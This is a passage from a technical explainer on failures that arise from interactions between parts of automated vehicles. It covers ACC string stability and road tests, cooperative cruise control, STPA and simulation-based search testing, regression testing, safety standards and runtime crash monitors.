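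One car following a steady leader always settles if k₁ and k₂ are positive. With these values, it corrects nearly all of a gap error within about 20 seconds. An engineer who tested a single car this way would find nothing wrong.

### Why the disturbance grows

If the car ahead suddenly slows from 25 to 20 metres a second, the follower's target gap shrinks from 30 metres to 24, so it should end up 6 metres closer. But the follower takes about 5 seconds to slow to 20 metres a second, and by then it is 8 metres closer. To regain the other 2 metres, it has to drive more slowly than the car ahead for a while, and its speed drops to about 19.8 metres a second. The next car therefore has to react to a slowdown of more than 5 metres a second. A longer time gap would help because the target gap would shrink by more than 6 metres, leaving the follower less distance to regain.

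The general condition takes a little algebra. The gap changes at a rate equal to the difference between the two speeds. Differentiating the formula and writing s for "rate of change of" gives the follower's speed disturbance divided by that of the car ahead:

G(s) = (k₂s + k₁) / (s² + (k₁h + k₂)s + k₁)

The denominator determines whether one car settles down. To find out whether a line does, engineers set s = iω, where ω is the frequency of an oscillation in speed. The size of G is then the factor by which that oscillation grows or shrinks at each car. It is at most 1 when

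k₁² + k₂²ω² ≤ (k₁ − ω²)² + (k₁h + k₂)²ω²

After cancelling k₁² and dividing by ω², this becomes 0 ≤ ω² + k₁²h² + 2k₁k₂h − 2k₁. Very slow oscillations, with ω close to zero, are the hardest to satisfy. Setting ω to zero and dividing by k₁ leaves the condition for string stability:

k₁h² + 2k₂h ≥ 2

The same result follows from Korbmacher and colleagues' general condition for car-following models. It also shows why a car should not keep a fixed distance at all speeds, because h would then be zero and the left side could never reach 2.

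In the example, the left side is 0.1 × 1.2² + 2 × 0.5 × 1.2, or about 1.34, so the line is unstable. An oscillation that repeats about every 40 seconds grows fastest, by a factor of 1.033 at each car. A driver would not notice the extra 3 percent, but the increases compound along the line. A 1 m/s oscillation becomes about 1.4 m/s after 10 followers and 1.9 m/s after 20. With a time gap of about 1.71 seconds or more, the oscillation would not grow.

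An unstable line amplifies only some disturbances. In this line, oscillations with periods shorter than about 25 seconds shrink, and one that repeats every 10 seconds loses about a third of its size at each car. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues found something similar in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019), when they fitted a model to a 2015 luxury electric car. Its ACC was string unstable, yet some disturbances faded in simulated lines of moderate length. A short test with the wrong disturbance could therefore make an unstable system look stable.

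### Tests of cars on the market

In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019), Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues tested seven 2018 models from two makers. Each car followed a lead car through set changes of speed, and the tests covered more than 1,200 miles in total. They then fitted the formula above, plus a sensor delay of up to a second, to each car's movements. All seven were string unstable at both their shortest and longest gap settings.

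With the fitted values, the sum in the condition above is between about 0.3 and 0.9, well short of the 2 that stability requires. The condition also ignores the delay, which makes the cars even less stable. A longer gap setting helped less than the formula suggests. In one sedan, the longest setting raised h from 0.8 to 2.1 seconds, but k₂ fell by half, so the sum rose only from 0.59 to 0.74.

To check this result, the researchers had seven identical sedans follow a lead car at 50 mph with their ACC at the shortest setting. When the leader slowed to 44 mph, each car braked harder than the one ahead of it. The last slowed to below 25 mph, where its ACC switched off and the driver had to take over. The 6 mph drop in speed had grown to 25 mph, increasing by an average of about 23 percent per car. The fitted model had predicted a drop of 21 mph, a slight underestimate.

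Korbmacher and colleagues describe a 2019 test on public roads in the Netherlands, in which Knoop and colleagues drove seven cars with ACC for almost 500 km in an ordinary mix of traffic conditions. Other drivers repeatedly cut into the line. Lines of more than three or four cars became so unstable that they risked collisions.

In tests at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Makridis, Mattas and colleagues (2020) measured response times of 1.7 to 2.5 seconds, while the cars' shortest time gaps were only a little over 1 second. Even slight changes in road slope set off growing disturbances.

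*Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control* (Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues, 2021) describes a larger test in Hungary with ten rented cars of various brands, including electric ones. On a nearly flat circular track, a programmed lead car braked and sped up again while the others followed. In one set of tests, the leader slowed from 40 to 20 km/h. The last column of the table shows how much lower the traffic flow was in those tests while the line sped up than while it slowed down.

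| Time gap setting | Typical disturbance at the last car, compared with the second | Drop in flow (vehicles an hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | More than twice as large | 407 |
| Medium | About the same | 106 |
| Long | About half as large | 4 |

The long setting did much better here than in the American tests. The speeds were lower, and at 30 km/h some cars using it left gaps of over 4 seconds, about twice the longest gap that Gunter and colleagues had fitted.

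On a second track, with hills and curves, even the long gap setting typically amplified disturbances. The lead car held an almost constant 30 km/h. In one run with short gaps, the first car slowed to 26 km/h where a downhill stretch turned uphill, and the last slowed to almost 10 km/h. Some cars at the back came within 1.5 seconds of a collision at their current speeds. No cars crashed, but in several cases the driver or the automatic emergency brake had to intervene.

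People also cause traffic waves, so ACC should be compared with human driving. On the hilly track, human-driven followers used 11 to 17 percent more energy at the wheels than the lead car, depending on speed, while followers using ACC at the short setting used 24 to 29 percent more than the lead car. One model, a Toyota RAV4, seemed to avoid amplifying disturbances on both tracks, though Ciuffo and colleagues caution that its place in the line may have affected the result. If further tests confirmed the result, it would mean that makers could avoid the instability by designing ACC differently.

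The cars in these detailed tests date from 2019 or earlier. Newer ones may behave differently, but there is little sign of it so far. In *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication*, Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2024) report that at short gaps, current cars may lack even platoon stability, a simpler requirement. Korbmacher and colleagues also conclude in a 2025 review that the systems on sale are not string stable.

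### Single cars that damped a wave

One suitably controlled car can also calm the traffic around it. Stern, Cui and colleagues (*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, 2017) put 21 or 22 cars on a single-lane ring 260 metres around. They asked the drivers to follow the car ahead as they would in rush-hour traffic and to close any gap that opened. In each of three experiments, a stop-and-go wave appeared within three minutes without any outside cause. The researchers then changed how one car drove.

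In experiment A, software held the car at a speed chosen by an observer, slowing it only when the gap ahead became unsafe. In B, a trained person drove in much the same way. In C, the software calculated the target speed from the car's average speed over the previous 38 seconds. The table compares traffic when the wave first appeared with the best period under control.

| Measure | A: set speed | B: trained driver | C: own average speed |
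|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in speed | −80.8% | −49.5% | −54.7% |
| Fuel use | −42.5% | −22.1% | −28.1% |
| Hard braking | −98.6% | −76.2% | −74.4% |
| Cars passing per hour | +14.1% | +9.8% | −2.5% |

These controllers succeed where ordinary ACC fails because they let the gap vary. When the car ahead speeds up, the controlled car lets it pull away, then uses the extra space when the car ahead slows down again, so less of the wave reaches the cars behind. The controllers also need the right target speed. In experiment A, a target of 7.5 metres a second worked best. When the researchers raised it to 8, which was faster than the rest of the traffic could go, the wave returned.

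The number of such cars a road needs depends on how much the other cars amplify oscillations. In the worked example, a car that halved the size of an oscillation would cancel the growth from about 21 ordinary cars. It would cancel the growth from only three of the sedans that Gunter and colleagues tested, because a dip grew by about 23 percent with each car in that line.

Real freeways also have several lanes, so other drivers can move into the space that a controlled car leaves. In 2022, researchers tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville with 100 vehicles. According to *Teaching Cars to Drive*, a 2025 tutorial, their cruise controllers used reinforcement learning, and the team reported smoother flow, less congestion and lower energy use for all drivers. In a separate analysis, *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) found that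 a single car driving differently in one of the four lanes reduced the swings in speed around it.

The Nashville results are harder to interpret than those from the ring. On the ring, the same drivers drove with the controller on and off, but nobody can repeat a morning's freeway traffic without the controlled cars. Roadside cameras help because they track every vehicle on a 4.2-mile stretch, which gives researchers many mornings to compare. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses nine weeks of these recordings from 2024 to estimate what smoothing could save, rather than what the 100 vehicles achieved.

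### Why short gaps are attractive

Drivers have good reasons to choose a short gap. Other cars are more likely to cut into a long one, and each time that happens the ACC has to slow down to restore the distance. A long gap can also feel like falling behind, since people in traffic usually leave 1 to 2 seconds. The international standard for ACC allows settings from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds, which includes both stable and unstable values in the worked example.

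Short gaps also fit more cars on the road while traffic is steady. At 30 metres a second, if each car and its standstill distance take up 7 metres, a lane with time gaps of 1.2 seconds carries about 2,500 cars an hour. With gaps of 1.71 seconds it carries about 1,850, a quarter fewer. But instability can cancel this advantage. In the Hungarian tests, only the short setting matched human drivers' flow of around 2,000 vehicles an hour. After the 20 km/h dip, the short setting's flow fell to about that of the medium setting.

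A maker could keep the gap at 1.2 seconds and have the car respond more strongly to changes in speed. In the example, raising k₂ from 0.5 to about 0.77 is enough to stop braking from growing along the line. The car would then copy more of the small speed changes ahead, which passengers may find unpleasant. Korbmacher and colleagues conclude that makers have put individual comfort and smooth driving first, and that this makes the systems slow to respond. The buyer gets a smoother ride, but the instability affects drivers further back, who had no say in the choice.

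Regulation has not corrected this. Ciuffo and colleagues explain that the law treats ACC as a comfort feature under the driver's supervision, so makers did not have to show that it was string stable. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, adopted in 2020, sets minimum time gaps, but they are close to those of the cars tested in Hungary, and the regulation does not require string stability. Ciuffo and colleagues want such a requirement for both ACC and more advanced automated vehicles.

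Such a requirement would be easier to write than one for the clashing blog add-ons. In a line of cars, the growth factors multiply, so if no car amplifies an oscillation at any frequency, no mixture of those cars will either, whatever their order. The requirement can therefore be a limit that a maker tests on one car. The mathematics assumes that cars respond in proportion to small disturbances, but real ones may brake more readily than they accelerate. Hills also complicate matters, and Ciuffo and colleagues acknowledge that checking the requirement in every driving condition would be difficult.

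### What communication between cars changes

An ACC radar measures distance and relative speed, so the car responds only after the one ahead has begun to slow. In cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC), the car ahead also transmits data such as its acceleration. A simple version adds a term to the formula, k₃ × acceleration of the car ahead, with k₃ between 0 and 1. The condition for string stability becomes

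k₁h² + 2k₂h ≥ 2(1 − k₃)

With k₃ = 0.5 and the other values unchanged, the shortest stable time gap falls from 1.71 seconds to about 0.92. This calculation ignores delays in sending the message and applying the brakes, which limit how closely real cars can follow.

Korbmacher and colleagues report that in 2014, Milanés and Shladover tested a line of four cars equipped with both adaptive cruise control (ACC) and cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC), which lets cars communicate. The line was unstable with ACC and stable with CACC. Korbmacher and colleagues also cite work by Gong and colleagues suggesting that a car gets much of the benefit of communication by communicating only with the car directly ahead.

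*Experimentally-Driven Analysis of Stability in Connected Vehicle Platooning* (2025) tested four experimental vehicles in a line, each using data from two vehicles ahead. In simulations of electric cars, *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026) found that the line was unstable with a time gap of 0.2 seconds but stable above 0.4 seconds. The review *Adaptive Cruise Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that a lane could carry up to about 4,000 vehicles an hour if every car had cooperative adaptive cruise control.

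That figure assumes every car has CACC. A driver who buys it gains little until the car ahead can transmit, and Korbmacher and colleagues consider it uncertain whether the technology will spread soon. *Multianticipation for string stable Adaptive Cruise Control and increased motorway capacity* considers an alternative in which a car responds to several vehicles ahead without communicating with them. Attentive human drivers already do this when they react to brake lights further up the road.

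Communication also adds a component that can fail. If the messages stopped while the cars in the example were following at 0.92 seconds, the left side of the original condition would be only about 1, so the line would be less stable than with ordinary ACC at 1.2 seconds. For the line to become stable again at 25 metres a second, each car would have to drop back by about 20 metres. It could do that only by slowing down, which would send a new disturbance to the cars behind.

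## Finding such failures before deployment

A manufacturer can check string stability by testing a single car because the growth factors multiply along the line of cars. Most other interaction failures can't be checked this way, and every part may pass its own test while the combination remains dangerous.

*A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) gives an example loosely based on Alice, a driverless vehicle that the California Institute of Technology entered in a 2007 competition. Alice approached a junction where other cars were already waiting, detected them and braked to give way. Braking tipped the vehicle forward, so its lidars pointed at the road and no longer detected the other cars. When Alice stopped and levelled out, the lidars detected them again. The software treated them as new arrivals, so Alice drove into the junction ahead of them.

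Separate tests would probably have found nothing wrong with the lidars, the brakes or the rule that later arrivals wait. Component tests use inputs that testers consider normal, such as lidar readings from a level vehicle. At the junction, braking tilted the vehicle and changed those readings. The software then made much the same mistake as Uber's in Tempe, which discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions when it reclassified her.

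### Too many combinations and too few trials

Engineers can test features together, but there are soon too many combinations to test in the time available. A car with 30 features has 435 pairs of features and 4,060 groups of three. Each group of three can be ranked by priority in six ways. Testing every group of three in every order under ten combinations of weather and road would take 243,600 tests. At one minute per test, one computer would need 169 days, and each test would cover only one set of speeds and distances.

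Most of those groups never interact, and a company can use many computers. A harder problem is that a test with no failures doesn't rule out rare ones. A car that fails in 0.3 percent of trials has about a 5 percent chance of passing 1,000 independent trials (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). A developer who sees no failures in 1,000 trials can therefore rule out failure rates above about 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence, but not lower ones. At about that rate, a fleet that meets 2,000 stopped school buses a day could still drive past six of them. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million trials without a failure.

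The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real traffic. A thousand simulations of nearly the same bus on nearly the same street amount to far fewer than a thousand independent trials. Developers therefore need to choose tests that the system is likely to fail, either by reasoning about the design or by searching for failures in simulation.

### STPA in four steps

Slides from INCOSE, a society of systems engineers, show why System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) considers more than broken parts. In their example, a spacecraft shut down its engines 40 metres above the ground. Sensors on its legs produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers had started the landing software early to spread the computer's workload, so the software received those signals and treated them as a touchdown. The software met its requirements, but they did not mention the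 false signals.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) uses a control loop to describe the same kind of accident. A controller sends commands to a process, such as an engine, and receives feedback from it. The controller uses this feedback to maintain a process model, its stored estimate of the process's current state. The lander's model was wrong because the feedback was wrong, so a command that would have been safe on the ground destroyed the spacecraft.

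The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the analysis into four steps. The simplified version below applies them to a driverless car that has stopped for a school bus.

1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The main loss is an injured child. The hazard is that the car moves near the bus while children may be crossing. Analysts also set the boundary of the system here, and they should include the remote staff who can influence the car.
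2. **Draw the control structure.** The planner commands the brakes and motor. It receives feedback from perception and prediction, requests from other features and answers from remote staff. The staff receive images from the car. The company controls them all through software releases and procedures, and learns about problems through reports from the road.
3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** Analysts take each command and ask in which circumstances it could lead to a hazard.
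4. **Write causal scenarios.** For each unsafe control action, they work out what could bring it about.

*Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four ways a command can be unsafe. The table applies them to the command "hold the car still for the bus".

| How the command can be unsafe | What happens at the bus |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The car never stops, although the stop arm is out |
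| The controller gives it when it is unsafe | The car stops abruptly in fast traffic for a parked bus with its signals off |
| The timing is wrong | The car brakes so late that it stops beside the bus, where children cross |
| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | The car drives on while the stop arm is still out |

The last row describes what Waymo's cars did but not why, so the analysts would next write scenarios in which a car that has correctly stopped begins to move.

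| Part of the control loop | Scenario |
|---|---|
| Feedback from the sensors | A lorry hides the flashing lights, and the software treats them as off |
| Answer from remote staff | An agent wrongly answers that the signals are off |
| Choice between aims | Another feature requests movement to clear the way for a priority vehicle, and the planner ranks this above holding still |
| Execution of the command | The brakes do not hold on a slope, and the car creeps forward |

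The row on the choice between aims would have exposed the conflict that Waymo reported in 2025. It leads to a requirement that a car must never stop waiting for a bus with its signals on in order to clear the way. It also suggests a test in which a simulated bus keeps its stop arm out while the prediction software estimates that the car is blocking the bus. The row on remote staff covers the wrong answer given in Austin in January 2026.

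The tables are easy to write in hindsight. In the summer of 2025, this scenario would have been one of hundreds or thousands that analysts had to consider across all the car's commands. They would have had to think of a school bus both as something to wait for and as something to make way for. A team might not have reopened its analysis for a new prediction method. STPA would have helped by making analysts ask what else could move the car while it was supposed to wait, which they could have done without knowing about any incident.

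Reaching the right answer would still have depended on how thoroughly they worked. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to write scenarios, partly because new analysts can get stuck at that step and partly to help reviewers find gaps. STPA also lists possible causes without estimating how often each will occur, so a team still has to decide which to deal with first.

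### Drafts from language models

Filling in hundreds of rows is slow, so using a language model to do it is attractive. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a free tool that uses language models to complete parts of an STPA. They tested it on real analyses by engineers and researchers, and report that the models completed the tasks "with a high degree of accuracy".

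That is good evidence that a model can save analysts time, but weaker evidence that it can find hazards they would miss. If the model is scored against the human analysis, a hazard that both missed does not lower its score, and a genuine hazard that only the model found might even be marked as an error. A more demanding test would give the model a system's design from before a known failure and count how many false alarms engineers had to read before they reached the real cause. The failure would have to be absent from the model's training data.

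*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) proposes a hazard analysis in which a language model also validates its own results. This check could catch inconsistencies and skipped steps, but a model that checks its own analysis may overlook the same hazard twice.

Work on smart homes shows more precisely what automated checks miss. *SHACR* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model and a graph of how devices affect their surroundings to look for conflicts between household automation rules. It was most reliable at finding direct contradictions, such as two rules that set the same device to different states. Physical conflicts, such as the earlier one between a heater and a window, do not appear in the text of the rules, but the system could find them once the graph specified each device's effects on the home.

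The hardest conflicts required the model to judge whether a side effect was unwanted. The system found only 52 percent of these, and its misses were concentrated in homes with long chains of effects. Although homes are simpler than robotaxis and the experiment did not use STPA, a hazard analysis of a car requires similar judgements, such as whether an attempt to clear the way is unwanted at that moment. For now, the results support using a language model to draft rows for people to correct and extend, with engineers still responsible for deciding what is missing.

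### Searching for conflicts in simulation

In simulation, a computer can try thousands of situations without anyone thinking of each one. Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, tested a partly self-driving system this way. The system came from IEE, a company in Luxembourg, and had four features: cruise control that followed the car ahead, traffic sign recognition, pedestrian protection and automatic emergency braking. Each could issue commands to brake or accelerate, and an integration component decided which to send to the brakes and throttle. IEE's engineers had written two sets of rules for resolving conflicts, so the researchers tested two versions of the system.

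Each test placed the car on a road with one car ahead, one pedestrian and one traffic sign. The search could change their positions, the speeds of the cars and pedestrian, the pedestrian's walking direction and the fog's density. It used a genetic algorithm, which starts with varied random scenarios, keeps those closest to a failure, then combines and alters them to create the next batch.

The main innovation was how the researchers measured closeness to a failure. For each rule in the integration component and each safety requirement, a scenario received a score between 3 and 0:

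- Above 2, the scenario has not yet triggered the rule.
- From 2 down to just above 1, it has triggered the rule, but the integration component has not replaced the responsible feature's command with a less safe one.
- From 1 down to just above 0, the component has done so, but the car has not broken the requirement.
- At 0, the car has broken the requirement, for example by hitting the pedestrian.

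Suppose pedestrian protection calls for 80 percent braking, but the integration component sends 40 percent. Even if the pedestrian isn't hit, the score marks the scenario as promising, and the search tries variations of it. A search that recorded only crashes would get no information from this near miss.

Ben Abdessalem and colleagues counted a failure as an interaction failure only if the complete system broke a requirement in a scenario where the responsible feature, running alone, did not. They compared their score with two simpler ones, running each search 20 times on each version for 12 hours per run.

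| What the search tried to do | Average failures found, version 1 | Average failures found, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger every rule | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Trigger every rule and break requirements | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Trigger every rule, override features unsafely and break requirements | 5.9 | 7.2 |

All the searches triggered every branch of the integration component's rules. Branch coverage, a common measure of how thorough testing is, was therefore 100 percent even for searches that found hardly any of the failures. Triggering a rule once is not enough to test it, because the rule can work in one situation and be dangerous in another.

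The researchers showed engineers at IEE four randomly chosen failures. The engineers agreed that all four came from interactions, had not known about any of them, and identified rule changes that would prevent them. This convincingly supports the method, though four is a small sample. Nobody knows how many failures the two versions contained, so the averages do not show what share the search found. The system was also an early model with four features, much smaller than a robotaxi's software. A follow-up paper, *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems*, extended the work to repairing such failures.

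Searches that treat the whole driving system as a closed box look for any failure, so they tend to find those caused by the weakest module. *MoDitector* (2025) directs the search at a chosen module instead, which gives engineers a wider range of causes to study. Interaction failures may have no faulty module to target, so finding them would still require a score that covers the connection between modules.

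### Cars that react to one another

IEE's system was tested with a pedestrian and another car, but not with another copy of itself. Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that such tests miss some collisions. In their example, a driverless car avoids another car that follows a fixed path. When both cars run driving software from the same starting points, each reacts to the other and they collide. The honking in Waymo's lot also depended on cars reacting to each other, so a simulation in which the other cars followed scripts could have missed it.

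The EVITA tool fills a simulated road with several copies of the driving software. It records an interaction when a car changes its planned path and another car, a traffic light or a sign probably caused the change. Its search favours scenarios with many different interactions and few cars, so that engineers can understand what went wrong.

Cavaleri and colleagues compared EVITA with DoppelTest, an earlier tool that also uses several driverless cars but searches directly for collisions and traffic violations. On Baidu's Apollo software, EVITA produced 53 collisions of 14 types, and DoppelTest produced 30 of four types. The researchers classified collisions by point of impact, angle and relative speed. EVITA also found more traffic violations. On highways and suburban roads, where the researchers tested a different planner, EVITA found more types of collision than DoppelTest on every map.

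They conclude that more varied interactions lead to more varied collisions. The Apollo results fit this poorly, because DoppelTest triggered slightly more kinds of interaction than EVITA but found fewer types of collision. The simpler scenarios may have helped EVITA in some other way. Most of the collisions happened at relative speeds of about 10 to 20 km/h, so we can infer little from the totals about how many would have caused serious injuries.

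### Testing again after a change

Waymo's school bus problem appeared when a new prediction method began to supply an old feature. Regression testing, or repeating tests after a change to check that earlier abilities still work, is meant to catch this. A sensible rule is that a change to one component triggers tests of every feature that uses its output, directly or through other features. Under that rule, the new prediction method would have triggered tests for giving way, merging and clearing the way for buses, even though nobody had edited the code for those features.

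Following the rule requires an accurate record of what each feature reads. Software tools can trace much of this, but not influences that pass through the physical world. Alice's brakes changed its lidars' readings by tilting the vehicle, without sending them any data, so a map of software dependencies would have omitted the connection. Almost every feature in a driving system also depends on perception, so a small change to perception may require running nearly every test.

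Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, show how quickly testing time grows. Testing only two features, adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, on seven simulated vehicles and 22 driving scenarios took 224 tests and about 59 hours. To save time after an update, their method starts with the tests that came closest to failing before it. If the cars had to stay at least 20 metres apart, for example, a test in which they came within 21 metres would run before one in which they came no closer than 60.

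For some updates, the method saved up to about four hours and still selected 95.6 percent of the tests that would have revealed a failure. Across all five updates, it saved up to about 3.3 hours on average but selected only 78.8 percent of those tests, so a company that skipped the unselected tests would miss about a fifth of the ones that reveal failures. Using the method to decide which tests to run first is less risky, because the company can still run the rest before release.

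Bombarda and colleagues found that the method works best when the tests closest to failing are the same before and after an update. An interaction failure can occur in a test that the system used to pass easily. Before August 2025, a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus and stayed there would presumably have passed by a wide margin, so the test that could reveal the failure might have come near the end of the list.

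Engineers can avoid relying on old margins by running the old and new versions through the same scenario and looking for differences. This is called differential testing, and *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) combines it with an automated search for scenarios in which the two versions behave differently. A difference is not necessarily a fault, since engineers change software to make it behave differently. But the comparison would show that a car that used to wait for a bus now drives past it, even if no one had written a rule about buses and priority vehicles.

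### When testing one part is informative

Learned components are a further difficulty because engineers cannot see how retraining changed a model by reading its code. In *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) studied simulated robots that used a separate learned module for each of a task's four phases: reaching, grasping, lifting and placing. In a task where two arms fitted a peg into a hole, one module succeeded 88 percent of the time when tested alone, and none of the others exceeded 32 percent. Including the best module changed the success rate of the whole task by up to 52 percentage points.

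Qin and colleagues then considered 48 possible module replacements and asked whether each would make the whole task less successful. They took the reference answer from 100 trials of the task. Testing each module alone gave the right answer in 75 percent of cases, the same as rerunning the whole task. The full rerun did not always match the reference because it allowed a tolerance of five percentage points, while the reference allowed none. A combined method, which reran the whole task only when the individual results were close, was right in 81 percent of cases and took half the effort of rerunning everything.

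These results are a reason not to dismiss component tests. When one module is much better than the others and the robot cannot finish without it, testing that module alone reveals a lot. But a quarter of the answers were wrong, and the experiment measured task completion, not harm. A module could improve the success rate while also making the robot push harder against obstacles. Comparing the modules' behaviour without running them on the task did not identify the best one, which fits the poor record of held-out scores for learned policies.

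Developers can also keep a failure as a permanent test. If they save only the original scenario, an updated system may pass by coincidence, for example because the car now arrives half a second later. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) extracts the pattern behind a failure and generates controlled variations of it. It then uses records of each run to determine whether the original mechanism has returned or a different problem has produced the same visible result. Such tests could help show whether Waymo's hotfix resolved the 2025 conflict.

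### What the standards ask for

ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise without a fault. It concerns the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means freedom from unreasonable risk when a vehicle function works as built but is inadequate for the situation. The inadequacy may lie in the specification, such as a wrong ranking of aims, or in performance, such as a camera that does not work properly in low sun. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions of a car's electrical and electronic systems.

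ISO 21448 asks developers to identify the conditions that can turn such an inadequacy into a hazard, change the design and test the result. It divides scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers should reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until they can justify that the remaining risk is acceptable. At a school bus, the triggering condition would be an estimate that the car is in the way while the stop arm is out. Before September 2025, that scenario was apparently unknown and hazardous.

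The standard also covers foreseeable misuse. *Simulation-Based Application of Safety of The Intended Functionality to Mitigate Foreseeable Misuse* (2025) uses a driving simulator in a case study to test measures against drivers misunderstanding what an automated system can do. A test with a simulated driver who always responds as instructed would not cover this interaction between driver and system.

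UL 4600 applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. The third and most recent edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), includes vehicles that operate in a group, such as a platoon, as well as interactions with people and human contributions such as maintenance. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) explains that the standard calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), introduced long lists of prompts for developers to consider.

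For the school bus, a developer might claim that its car stays stopped until the bus turns off its signals. In the safety case, the developer would then have to explain why no other goal can override that rule, what the car does when the lights are hidden, and how often remote staff give wrong answers. A thousand simulations without a failure could be part of the evidence, but the developer would also have to show that they represent real encounters with buses and that a failure rate of 0.3 percent, which they would not rule out, is acceptable.

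This approach can expose a missing link between parts better than a checklist of component tests. But a persuasive argument may rest on a false assumption. The standard's prompts and an independent assessor make that less likely, but the argument will still omit any scenario that nobody has thought of.

### Situations outside the list

An automated search covers only the situations its designers allow it to vary. The search of IEE's system could adjust the fog and the pedestrian's speed, but its simulated world had no school bus, so a longer search would not have produced one. EVITA's cars meet other cars but no pedestrians. A count of 435 pairs has the same limit because it includes only the features on the list, so it would miss a crane holding a humanoid robot off the floor.

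A simulator may also share the assumptions of the system it tests. Uber's software did not give pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. The software could have passed every test if the company had tested it only with simulated people who crossed at crosswalks.

*Towards Illusions Awareness in Cyber-Physical System's Design* (2026) describes a small drone that follows the walls of a flat. The designers assume that its sensor will detect a wall in time and that the drone can locate itself accurately. If the location estimate is wrong, the drone may fly too close to a wall while its own data show a safe distance. A simulator that gives the drone its exact position would hide this problem. If engineers write down the assumptions, they can deliberately break each one in a test.

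Using several simulators can remove some errors peculiar to one of them. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a search that uses several simulators to test a lane-keeping system, then repeats the failed tests because a simulator may give different results for the same scenario. But the simulators can all give the same wrong result, particularly if none of them models the tilt of a braking vehicle or a person under a car. Rueß argues that no "digital twin", a detailed virtual copy of a system, can match the real world completely, and warns that machines may behave unexpectedly when they leave simulation.

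Trials with real machines avoid the simulator's errors, but people still have to choose what to test. Waymo could easily have tested a full parking lot, but someone first had to realize that parked cars needed testing. Developers can find more situations to test by asking people who will encounter the machines at work, such as school bus drivers, fire dispatchers and road crews. These people know many situations that engineers do not, although few will have seen several hundred identical cars arrive at once.

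## Detecting such failures in operation and after an incident

Failures that testing misses can be hard to notice on the road, because a system that does what its software specifies reports no error. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes a bug in Baidu's Apollo software that made the prediction module wrongly estimate that a car ahead would get in the way. Apollo stayed behind that car although it had room to overtake. Nothing crashed, and the mistake would have looked like careful driving to an observer.

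A useful check has to test what is happening in the world rather than whether the software is working as designed. When Waymo's cars drove past school buses in 2025, the planner was obeying its rules, so checking its compliance would not have revealed the danger. Checking whether the car was moving while the bus's stop arm was out would have revealed it.

### How a runtime monitor works

A runtime monitor is a separate check that watches a running system and intervenes or raises an alarm when a stated condition is violated. For the school bus, engineers could build one in four steps:

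1. They state the condition: the car must not move while it is close to a school bus with its stop arm out.
2. They choose evidence that does not come from the planner, such as the wheel speed and a separate camera program that looks only for stop arms.
3. They set a threshold, such as a stop arm in three consecutive images.
4. They choose a response, such as holding the brakes and alerting remote staff.

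This monitor covers one hazard that somebody anticipated, but a learned monitor can cover more. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) trained one to estimate whether Apollo would crash within the next three seconds. It reads the messages that Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control modules produce 20 times a second. They tested it in simulation, with other cars cutting in on a highway and crossing traffic at a junction.

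They set two alarm thresholds, aiming for false alarms in 5 percent or 1 percent of the moments that did not precede a crash. In the table, a run counts as an alarm if the monitor raised at least one during it. The last column follows from their reported precision, the share of alarms that came in runs with a crash.

| Situation and target | Crashes with an alarm | Safe runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
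| Highway, 5% | 25 of 25 | 42 of 50 |
| Highway, 1% | 21 of 25 | 30 of 50 |
| Junction, 5% | 98 of 99 | 26 of 33 |
| Junction, 1% | 64 of 99 | 4 of 33 |

With a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the monitor raised at least one alarm in most safe highway runs, because the average highway run lasted about 22 seconds and gave it more than 400 chances to do so. When the researchers required three alarms in a row on the highway at the stricter target, the monitor still raised alarms in 19 of the 50 safe runs and caught only 16 of the 25 crashes. Ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer alarms, since these runs were full of sudden braking and tight merges.

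At the junction, the median warning came 2.8 seconds before the crash. In that time, a car braking at 7 m/s², the limit in Uber's software, can slow by about 44 mph. A simple monitor that divides distance by closing speed detected every junction crash at the 5 percent target but gave only 1.1 seconds of warning, enough to slow by 17 mph.

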